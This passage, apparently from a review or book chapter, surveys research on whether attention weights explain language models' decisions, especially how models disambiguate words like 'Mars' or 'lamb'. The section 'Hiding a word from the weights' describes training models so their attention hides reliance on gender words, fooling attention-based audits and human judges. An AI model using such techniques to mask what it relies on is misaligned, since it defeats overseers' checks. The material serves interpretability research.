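When Moradi and colleagues also shuffled the weights, 68% of function words and 21% of content words stayed the same under at least one of the three ways of moving attention away from the top word. They concluded that attention can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions. For content words, however, the table suggests that the most attended German word was usually both necessary and sufficient.

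Even so, the weights may not explain how the translator resolves ambiguity. When it produces "accessible", it attends mostly to "verfügbar", the German word it is translating. A translator working on "The rover reached Mars" would probably also attend mostly to "Mars" when producing a word for the planet. But its encoder could already have added information from "rover" to the vector at "Mars", and those weights would not show this.

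### The defence of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected their argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that one set of weights can explain a prediction even if another set would explain it too.

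Jain and Wallace had acknowledged both possibilities in their paper, and maintained that if several explanations are valid, the model should highlight all of them. Finding another word that is sufficient for the label is an objection to the claim that "rover" was the reason for the label, but not to the claim that "rover" was sufficient for it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions of a kind that the model's training prepared it for. This definition supports the complaint about weights chosen by hand, because an ordinary model's training doesn't prepare it for such replacements. It also casts doubt on much of the evidence from word removal, because deleting words fails the same condition if the model never saw texts with gaps during training.

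Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on BiLSTMs, using six of the datasets. They first made all the weights equal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDb. It hardly changed for the two news datasets, going from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They excluded both, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One was 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations.

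Next, they trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights stayed similar for short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different alternative weights for those patients. This variation is also a problem for defenders of attention, because equally good models can have heatmaps that highlight different words.

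The other two tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new BiLSTM to match the original's predictions while using weights as different as possible:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

The constant λ sets how strongly training favours different weights. Another test used various sets of weights in a simple model that processes each word separately, to see which set helped it most. The table shows F1 scores.

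| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BiLSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM trained to use different weights | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple model with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model with weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model with the original BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
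| Simple model with a retrained BiLSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The first two rows support Jain and Wallace. A trained model can perform as well as the original with substantially different attention weights, so such weights don't come only from editing by hand. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found that editing by hand had greatly exaggerated how freely the weights can vary.

The last four rows support the view that attention weights help explain a model's output. The simple model did better with the original BiLSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. With a retrained BiLSTM's weights, it did worse than with equal weights on both sets of film reviews. Those weights came from retraining with a higher λ than in the second row, and at that λ the retrained diabetes model itself scored only 0.690. Poor performance by the retrained model can't explain the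 IMDb result, where that model scored 0.905 but its weights gave the simple model only 0.700.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention weights capture something meaningful about how words relate to labels. But identifying informative words is different from faithfully showing what a model relied on. A retrained BiLSTM might collect information from other words at the position of an uninformative word like "the" and attend to that position. Its weights would accurately show which position it relied on, but they would be useless to a model that processes each word separately.

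Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions on similar inputs involve similar reasoning, so the explanations should be similar too. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Both assumptions are doubtful, since two people can get the same answer to a sum by different methods and each describe their own method correctly. If models can also reach the same prediction by different reasoning, two models can have different attention weights and the same predictions without either set of weights being unfaithful.

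Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies the model. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input. On that view, the diabetes exception matters because attention may be faithful enough when a few words determine the answer and much less faithful otherwise.

### Hiding a word from the weights

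Attention weights might also be used to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a person's gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer could defeat such a check. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention weight on the forbidden words. If λ is 1, the penalty is 0.69 when A is 0.5 and 4.6 when A is 0.99. The penalty discourages the model from attending to these words but not from using them.

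One of their models was BERT, which makes its prediction from a special classification token. They penalised this token's attention to the forbidden words, averaged over heads. They also blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words, so that BERT couldn't copy information from a forbidden word to a permitted one.

| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy (weight) | With penalty: accuracy (weight) |
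|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon; gender words forbidden | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (below 0.001%) |
| Gender of a person in a biography; pronouns forbidden | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (below 0.001%) |
| Film review plus an irrelevant sentence; review forbidden | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.6% (below 0.001%) |

BERT needed the pronouns to reach 99.9% accuracy in the gender task, but its attention weights on them were close to zero. Penalising the largest weight in any head gave similar results, so inspecting each head separately would not reveal that BERT relied on the pronouns either.

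Manipulated attention weights also misled people. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students biographies from the physician-or-surgeon task, with words highlighted according to the weights of several BiLSTMs. All the models used gender and were about 96% accurate. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights, but none when they saw the manipulated weights. They still rated the manipulated explanations 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals. Explanations produced with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the influence of gender but scored only 1.00, because they usually highlighted a single uninformative word.

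The simpler models got around the penalty in different ways. The BiLSTM passed information about the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A model without an encoder couldn't pass information between words, so it learned longer vectors for the forbidden words to make up for their small weights. Multiplying weights by vector lengths, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, might reveal the longer vectors but not the information passed between words.

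These models put little attention weight on words they relied on because their training penalised that weight. Nothing in ordinary training penalises a language model for putting weight on "rover". The method also reduced accuracy in some cases, with the BiLSTM's accuracy on the film reviews falling from 76.9% to 61.0%. The results show that a model can depend heavily on a word that receives almost no weight, but they don't show how often this happens in models trained without such a penalty.

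### From class labels to word senses

Apart from the tests on BERT, these experiments are only indirect evidence about transformers. Most used one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, such as a BiLSTM, which could already move information between words. In a transformer, only attention can do this, so its full set of heatmaps narrows down what happened more than a BiLSTM model's single heatmap does. One transformer heatmap probably explains less than the BiLSTM model's, because it covers only one of many heads.

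The texts also differ in how many cues they contain. A long film review may contain dozens of words that reveal the writer's opinion, so no single word is likely to be necessary. "The rover reached Mars" has one strong cue, "rover", which makes it more like the diabetes records, where changing the weights did change the prediction. Attention to "rover" might therefore explain the output better than the results on film reviews suggest, but only tests on ambiguous words can confirm this.

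The biggest difference is that a classifier can label the sentence as astronomy from "rover" alone, without settling what "Mars" means. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of that label might therefore reveal nothing about the word's sense. A chatbot's output is also harder to test because the chatbot chooses from a whole vocabulary. As Serrano and Smith note, almost anything might change the output in tasks like this, so a change doesn't necessarily mean that the removed item was important.

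### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which notes that most of the earlier evidence came from classifiers. Some researchers still rely on the argument that an explanation need not be the only one. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats the weights on sentences in a legal case as one useful explanation of which laws the model selects. It supports this by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking how the predictions change. This test can show that those sentences mattered, but not that they were the only ones that did.

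Other researchers treat attention as one part of an explanation. Eggen and colleagues' method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. They compared several ways of ranking tokens in BERT classifiers. The table shows comprehensiveness, where higher is better, averaged over removals of up to half of the tokens. SHAP, a widely used method, runs the model many times with different tokens masked.

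| Ranking based on | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Weights between ordinary tokens | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.051 |
| Weights from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Weights from the classification token, with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention weights beat a random order on all three datasets, so they contain information about which tokens matter. Adding gradients improved the scores by about 65% or more and made them comparable to SHAP's, with much less computation. SHAP still scored better on sufficiency for IMDb and AG News. The weights between ordinary tokens, which include the weight from "Mars" to "rover", beat only the random order. Eggen and colleagues expected this, because such weights mostly reflect relations between tokens and do not directly determine the output. A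 test based on the final label may therefore undervalue them as evidence about how a model processes "Mars".

Evidence from text-generating models supports the same conclusion. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model was told not to use a particular word. When the model was choosing a word, its average attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when it disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, not a direct indicator of whether the model uses the information. However, the reported weights are averages over heads, so they could hide a few heads that behave differently when the model obeys.

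*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a survey of this research, treats inspecting weights as a way to generate hypotheses. On this approach, a dark square at "rover" is a reason to suspect that the head uses "rover" to interpret "Mars". Testing the suspicion requires an intervention, such as disabling the head and seeing what changes. Interventions can mislead too. If two heads do the same job, disabling either one may have little effect even though the model needs at least one of them.

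## Whether attention to the cue does the disambiguating

Several studies have measured attention on ambiguous words, and one also disabled the heads that attend most to the cue. The earliest measurements come from machine translation, where choosing the wrong sense often produces the wrong word.

### Translating ambiguous nouns

The German noun "Stelle" can mean a job or a place, so a translator into English has to choose. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, expected a translation model to attend more to the context when translating an ambiguous noun than when translating other words. Their transformer had an encoder, which reads the whole German sentence, and a decoder, which writes the English one from left to right. For each English word, the decoder draws on the encoder's vectors for the German words. This encoder-decoder attention uses the single-head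 formula given earlier, with queries from the English side and keys and values from the German side.

Tang and colleagues trained the model on 5.9 million sentence pairs and tested it on 6,330 German sentences with an ambiguous noun. They recorded the attention weight each noun received while the decoder produced its translation. They took the largest weight from any head in each layer and averaged these weights over the eight layers. They did the same for other words, and for an older recurrent translator with a single attention layer.

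| Model | Weight on ambiguous nouns | Weight on all nouns | Weight on all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

When translating an ambiguous noun, the decoder attended more to the noun itself than to its context, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. It also chose the right translation more often when the weight on the noun was larger. This is partly because the models often left a noun untranslated when its weight was below 0.3, which counted as an error.

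The decoder paid some attention to the context. The transformer's weight on the noun rose until the fifth layer and fell in the last one. In a sentence where "Stelle" meant a job, the eighth layer also attended to "garantiert" (guaranteed) and "Leuten" (people) while producing "job". But the recurrent network also translated "Stelle" correctly, with very little weight on "Leuten". Tang and colleagues concluded that encoder-decoder attention is not the main way these models use context to choose a sense. They suspected that the encoder had already added the context to the noun's vector.

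### The encoder's part

They tested this suspicion a year later, in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019). They trained a small classifier to predict whether the German noun matched a possible translation, given a vector for each. The table shows its accuracy with vectors from different parts of the transformer.

| Vector for the noun | German to English | German to French |
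|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| Encoder, last layer | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Decoder, last layer | 98.3% | 96.9% |

The starting vector is the same in every sentence, so at best it lets the classifier learn which sense is most common. The encoder's vector contains almost everything the classifier needs, and the decoder adds little. A classifier can show that the information is available but not that the decoder uses it. Still, the decoder probably does use it, since it translates most of these nouns correctly.

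Tang and colleagues then examined self-attention in the encoder, where German words attend to one another. In the first layer, 87% of the ambiguous nouns in the English experiment put their largest attention weight on themselves. From the second layer on, the weight on themselves dropped sharply and the weight on the context rose. In every layer, ambiguous nouns put less weight on themselves than nouns in general did.

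They also measured how widely each noun spread its weight, using entropy:

Eᵢ = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ

Entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one word and highest when every word has the same weight. For the four invented weights in the earlier example (0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20), the entropy is 1.17, compared with 1.39 for four equal weights. From the second layer on, ambiguous nouns had lower entropy than nouns in general, so their attention was concentrated on fewer words.

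The two studies are compatible because they measured attention at different stages. The encoder mixes information from the context into the vector at "Stelle", which is why the decoder then attends mainly to "Stelle".

Even in the encoder, the average attention weight on the context is a poor guide to how much disambiguation a layer does, so a heatmap of these weights could mislead. Most of the information about the sense was already present after the first layer, where the nouns attended mostly to themselves. The layer that gave the context the least weight therefore contributed the most to the disambiguation. The weights were averages over heads, and a single head attending to the right word may be enough to disambiguate the noun.

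In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) studied models that transcribe spoken French. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a model has to rely on a cue such as "les", the plural "the". They measured the cue's contribution by setting its value vectors to zero and checking how far the vector at the ambiguous word moved. In a model with only an encoder, the cue contributed strongly in the middle layers. In Whisper, which has an encoder and a decoder, the cue contributed mostly in the decoder, which relied on the written "les" it had just produced. The ambiguity here is between singular and plural rather than between senses, but the result suggests that a cue does not always take effect at the same stage.

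Chatbots such as GPT and Claude have no separate encoder, so all their attention is self-attention. The closest comparison is with the German nouns attending to their context, except that a chatbot can attend only to earlier words.

### "Marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb"

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) reports the most direct test on left-to-right models. It used 504 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". That word is the cue, and it determines whether the lamb is meat or an animal. The pairs cover 84 nouns, each of which appears in four sentences, two for each sense, which make six pairs. People had rated how related the two uses in each pair were, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (the same sense). The original collection also had ambiguous verbs, but their cues came after the verb, too late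 for a left-to-right model to use.

Rivière and Trott used models from the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All of the models were trained on the same text, and their developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during training. The checkpoints let Rivière and Trott watch attention and disambiguation develop together.

For each pair, they took the contextual vectors of the noun in the two sentences, u and v, and calculated the cosine distance between them:

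distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If a model separates senses as people do, this distance should be large for the pairs that people rated as unrelated. The score for each layer is R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that the distances predict.

By the end of training, the best layer of the 14-million-parameter model scored 0.15. The 410-million-parameter model scored 0.52, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model had the highest score, 0.60, close to the 0.64 agreement between people. The scores rose abruptly about 1,000 to 2,000 steps into a training run of 143,000 steps.

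The 14-million-parameter model has 24 heads, four in each of its six layers. Rivière and Trott recorded how much weight each head at the ambiguous noun gave to the cue. Head 2 in layer 3, written (3,2), gave it 0.76 on average, far more than a typical head. During training, the weights that (3,2) and (3,1) gave to the cue rose at about the same time as the model's score. Changes in some heads' attention could account for up to 77% of the variation in the score over training.

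On its own, this is weak evidence that the heads cause the improvement, because a model learns many things at once early in training. Rivière and Trott found, for example, that while disambiguation was improving, the 14-million-parameter models also learned that "wooden beam" is a more likely phrase than "beam wooden". Their progress on word order predicted the disambiguation score better than the number of training steps did. A head that learned to link adjectives to nouns could easily produce both patterns.

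### Moving the cue

In all the original sentences, the cue comes directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would seem to select the cue specifically. Rivière and Trott tested for this in several ways.

They first compared each head's weight on the cue with its weight on the previous word at every position in the sentence. At the end of training, (3,2) still gave the cue more weight than it gave previous words in general, so it does more than attend one word back. But when they inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", (3,2) attended mainly to "of", while (3,1) still attended to "friendly". In "The rover reached Mars", a head like (3,2) would presumably attend to "reached", so its heatmap could suggest that the model had missed the cue even if another head attended to it.

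They also changed the cue's part of speech. In "He swung the bat", the verb is the cue for an ambiguous noun, and in "The pond was drained", the noun is the cue for an ambiguous verb. In the 14-million-parameter model, these cues drew attention from two other sets of heads, mostly in layer 6, which hardly overlapped with each other or with the original pair. The small model therefore has several heads that respond to particular arrangements of words, some of which happen to contain a cue, and no general disambiguation head.

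The 410-million model has 384 heads, and some of them were much less fussy. Several attended to the cue both when a phrase separated it from the noun and when it was a verb or a noun. Rivière and Trott ranked all the heads by the average of five measures:

- how closely the head's attention to the cue followed the model's score during training
- its weight on cues that were nouns
- its weight on cues that were verbs
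- its preference for the cue over previous words in general
- its weight on the cue when a phrase like "sort of" came between

Six heads stood out, three of them in layer 1. This is consistent with larger models developing heads that attend to cues wherever they appear. But all five measures are based on attention weights, so they don't show whether these heads affect the sense the model gives the word.

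### Disabling the heads

Rivière and Trott tested whether the heads matter by ablation, which means disabling part of a model and measuring what changes. They altered the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, which determine where a head attends, and left the value and output matrices unchanged.

In one version, they filled both matrices with zeros. Ignoring any constants that the model adds, every query and key is then zero, and so is every score:

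sᵢⱼ = (0 · 0) / √dₖ = 0

The softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. At "Mars" in "The rover reached Mars", each of the four words would get 0.25. The head still copies information, but it no longer gives the cue more weight than the other words. The other version replaces the two matrices with those from the first training step, when the model had learned almost nothing, so the head has its own attention pattern but an untrained one.

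Any damage to layer 3 might lower the score, so they also disabled control heads. In the 14-million model these were (3,3) and (3,4), the other two heads in the layer. In the 410-million model, each of the six target heads had a lower-ranked control from its own layer. The table shows how much more the score fell with the target heads disabled than with the controls disabled, over the whole of training.

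| Model | Matrices set to zero | Matrices from step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million, best layer (3) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 410 million, average of all layers | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 410 million, best layer (24) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The effect is substantial for the 14-million-parameter model because its full score is only about 0.15. Disabling the target heads lowered the score more than disabling the controls, by an extra 21% of the intact model's score when the matrices were zero and an extra 33% with the step-1 matrices. Disabling head (3,1) did more harm early in training and disabling head (3,2) did more harm later, a shift Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton".

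This is better evidence than any heatmap, because only the attention pattern was changed and the vectors for the two senses then matched people's ratings less well. It supports the claim that attention to the cue helps to disambiguate the noun in this model, but the model is very small and separates senses poorly. Rivière and Trott also examined nine more copies of the 14-million-parameter model, trained from different random starting points. The head with the most attention to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest, so the label (3,2) applies only to the copy in which they found it.

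In the 410-million-parameter model, the effect was about 30 times smaller. It was clearest in the first 12 layers, and by the last layers the target heads mattered no more than the controls. This larger model is much better at separating the two senses of "lamb", but disabling one of the heads that seem best suited to doing this barely changes the final result.

### Why disabling a head may change little

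Some of the gap between the two models arises because one head is 1/24 of the heads in the smaller model but only 1/384 of those in the larger one. The larger model may also have many heads that carry the same information from "marinated" to "lamb", so that it can do without any one of them. Such redundancy is common. Kadem and Zheng cite Michel and others (2019), who found that they could remove 70% to 90% of BERT's heads with little loss of performance. Kadem and Zheng also describe a test that disabled each of the 48 heads in a six-layer transformer in turn, where only 17 caused a substantial drop in translation quality. Some heads with easily interpreted patterns turned out to be dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

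Redundant heads do the same work even when the model is intact. A model can also compensate when a part is disabled, because later parts respond differently without it. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single head is disabled, including heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model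 did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation rather than from other heads. This step rescales the residual stream before the model predicts a word. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream's vector, so the normalisation enlarges whatever is left, including other components' support for the correct word.

Either redundancy or self-repair could explain why the damage in the 410-million-parameter model faded in later layers. Rivière and Trott favour redundancy, but their test cannot distinguish the two. A small effect in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

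Disabling many heads together would be more informative. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used a model's weight matrices to find groups of heads well placed to pass information to one another. Disabling one such group reduced the model's ability to copy a sequence from earlier in the text by 94.7%. Nobody has reported a similar experiment on the heads that attend to cues for ambiguous words, so the 410-million-parameter model may depend heavily on attention to the cue but not on any single head.

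A recent study of a different task suggests that some heads still matter in very large models, despite the trend from 14 to 410 million parameters. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave six Pythia models sentences about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to predict "Mary". They disabled the heads that retrieve the name and compared the models at the point where this had removed 0.5 logits of those heads' contribution.

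| | 410 million | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Made up by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss in the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The 410-million-parameter model slightly overcompensated, while the 12-billion model lost about three quarters of the retrieval heads' contribution. Gupta and colleagues trace much of this to other heads that normally lower the predicted name's logit. When the retrieval heads stop working, these heads have less to counteract, so they subtract less and the output recovers. They normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410-million model but only 0.2 in the 12-billion model, so the larger model has much less to recover. The experiment tested name retrieval, which differs from choosing a word's sense, and it measured predictions rather than contextual vectors. Still, Pythia may compensate for disabled heads unusually well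 at 410 million parameters.

### More attention to the cue and worse results

If attention to the cue does the disambiguating, one might expect models that attend to it more to separate senses better. Trott and Rivière checked this in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026). They used 24 bidirectional models related to BERT, some trained on English or Spanish and others on many languages, and scored each layer with the same R² measure. They measured attention as the largest weight any head had given the cue up to that layer.

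More attention to the cue went with a lower score (a coefficient of −0.14), after accounting for model size, layer depth, how evenly the layer's vectors were spread out and how many tokens each noun was split into. Trott and Rivière had predicted the opposite. They suggest that better models may spread disambiguation over many heads, or that the largest single weight is a bad measure of attention to the cue.

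This is compatible with the ablation result. Disabling a head shows what happens within one model when its attention changes, whereas the comparison of 24 models is a correlation that other differences between the models could explain. The comparison still undermines the common shortcut of treating a darker square at the cue as a sign that a model has understood the word better.

### The missing test with "marinated pork"

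Comparing "lamb" with the unambiguous "pork" would test whether head (3,2) responds to ambiguity. If the head gives "marinated" the same weight before both words, it probably links nouns to their modifiers, and helps with "lamb" only because the modifier happens to be the cue. If it gives "marinated" more weight before "lamb", it responds to the ambiguity in some way. Rivière and Trott leave this comparison to future research.

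Their results favor the simpler explanation, at least for the small model. A head that stops attending to "friendly" when "sort of" is inserted is probably not responding to the two meanings of "lamb". The results are less clear for the 410-million model, whose best heads attend to cues in several positions. Tang and colleagues' finding that ambiguous German nouns attend to their context more than nouns in general do comes closest to evidence for the other explanation, but they compared different nouns in different sentences. Ambiguous nouns tend to be common, and the difference could come from that or from the kinds of sentence they occur in. Comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork" would keep the cue and the sentence the same.

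The answer affects how to describe the head, but not whether the head is useful. A person who always reads the adjective before a noun will usually work out which sense of "lamb" is meant without noticing that the word is ambiguous.

The ablation experiments have other gaps. Rivière and Trott measured attention in all the Pythia models but disabled heads in only two, and the larger is tiny by current standards. They also had human ratings only for the original sentences, so it is unknown whether the heads that still attend to "friendly" in "friendly sort of lamb" affect the noun's vector there. And R² measures how well distances between vectors match human ratings, not whether the model goes on to treat the lamb as food.

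### Labelling senses with attention weights

Attention weights might be useful for identifying a word's sense even if they are a poor explanation of how the model found it. Ion, Păiș and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Using Transformer's Attention Mechanism*, with 34 Romanian words and a Romanian version of BERT. They chose words whose senses are related and left out homonyms, which they considered too easy.

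For each occurrence of a word, they found the three words most strongly connected to it in every head of every layer. They used these words and their weights to build a vector for that occurrence, then clustered similar occurrences. If the method works, the occurrences of "Mars" that attend to "rover" and "orbit" should end up in one cluster and those that attend to "wrapper" and "caramel" in another. They also translated the sentences into English and chose the numbers of clusters that made the Romanian and English clusters match best. Finally, they used BERT's contextual vectors, rather than attention, to give each cluster a dictionary sense, with up to five labelled examples per sense.

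The method's average accuracy was 63.9%. The baseline skipped the clustering and gave all occurrences of a word the same sense, chosen in the same way, and scored 62.1%. The method did better than the baseline for 8 words, worse for 10 and the same for 16. Where it made no difference, one sense was usually so common that nearly all the occurrences fell into a single cluster.

Even the average gain of 1.8 percentage points depends on one word, the adjective "aerian" (aerial). The method scored 83.9% on it, while the baseline scored 0.3% because it happened to choose a sense that occurred three times in about a thousand examples. Without "aerian", the published scores average about 63.3% for the method and 64.0% for the baseline. Ion and colleagues had also used "aerian" to tune the method's settings.

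The 83.9% is lower than the 87% that always choosing the aviation sense would have achieved, since 869 of the 996 usable examples of "aerian" had that sense. The method found none of the examples of the four rarer senses. One encouraging result for "aerian" was that clusters based on attention agreed with the human labels better than clusters based on BERT's ordinary contextual vectors, with best scores of 18.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the attention score was the best from a search through many settings that did not apply to the ordinary vectors.

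Even much better accuracy would show only that the attention weights contain information about the word's sense, not that BERT depends on that information to settle the sense. A word's neighbours are good evidence of its meaning whether or not a model uses them. Somebody could sort sentences containing "Mars" quite well just by checking for "orbit" and "caramel". Attention weights that pick out such words can therefore be useful for labelling even if BERT uses that attention for grammar and separates the senses in some other way.

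There is now little reason to use attention weights for the labelling itself. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) gave language models an English sentence and a list of possible senses, and asked which one fitted. On 20 words with clearly distinct senses, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was right 97.0% of the time when it explained its answer first and 96.6% when it did not. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 90.1% and 83.3% respectively. These words were easier than the Romanian ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with 63.9%.

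## Why a head attends where it does

Disabling a head can show that its attention to "rover" matters, but not why it attends there. Researchers can now investigate the reasons, at least partly, by splitting an attention score into smaller contributions. This is the most direct test of the scoring reading of competition, in which features for the planet and the chocolate bar influence where a head at "Mars" attends.

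### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The most detailed work comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The method of Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, relies on the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors, one from each position. Sparse autoencoders can rewrite each vector as a sum of features, and the product of two sums is a sum over all pairs of terms. Let fₘ be the strength of feature m at the receiving position i, and gₙ the strength of feature n at the source position j. Then

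sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ fₘgₙMₘₙ + remaining terms

Mₘₙ = dₘW_Q W_Kᵀdₙᵀ / √dₖ

where dₘ and dₙ are the directions of the two features. The remaining terms come from the autoencoder's constant and from the part of each vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same sum and treats Mₘₙ as a potential that depends only on the model's weights. If we ignore normalisation and the distance between the words, Mₘₙ is the same in every sentence, and only the strengths change.

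Suppose "Mars" has a planet feature of strength 2 and a candy feature of strength 1, and "rover" has a spacecraft feature of strength 2 and a feature of strength 1 for nouns that follow "the". These numbers are invented.

| Feature at "Mars" | Feature at "rover" | Product of strengths | Mₘₙ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | Spacecraft | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Planet | Noun after "the" | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
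| Confectionery | Spacecraft | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Confectionery | Noun after "the" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The planet feature contributes 2.5 to the score of "rover" and the confectionery feature contributes −0.5, which add up to the score of 2 in the original example. Without the planet feature, the score would be −0.5, and if the other words' scores stayed the same, the weight on "rover" would fall from 0.53 to 0.09.

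### Aunt Sally

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the smaller Claude models. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier version of their method took the attention weights as given, so it could show that the model predicted "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it had attended there rather than to some other word.

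The feature pairs suggest two steps. At the first "Sally", a feature for first names matches a feature at "Aunt" for titles that precede names, and the heads involved copy the information that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads that carried most of the information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt", roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in the calculation of those heads' scores. The value vectors stayed the same, so any head that still attended to "Sally" would copy the same information. Once they had removed the feature, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This shows that the feature helps determine where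 the heads attend, separately from what they copy.

Kamath and colleagues had to change many heads at once, probably because of self-repair. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start attending to it. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. Redundancy alone would not explain this, because heads that had always done the same job would keep doing it with their weights frozen. Freezing the other heads might therefore also help explain why disabling heads had so little effect on "lamb" in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

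These accounts still leave out many pairs. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles independently match each other. The heads also generally tend to attend to names because of the constant on the receiving side. The same dark square can therefore have several causes.

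### Responding to a match or a mismatch

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether "The color of a banana is yellow" was true. It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two sets of heads at the colour word attended to "banana". Concordance heads attended when the two words fitted together, and discordance heads when they did not. The feature pairs explained the difference:

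| Feature pair | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Red and banana | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

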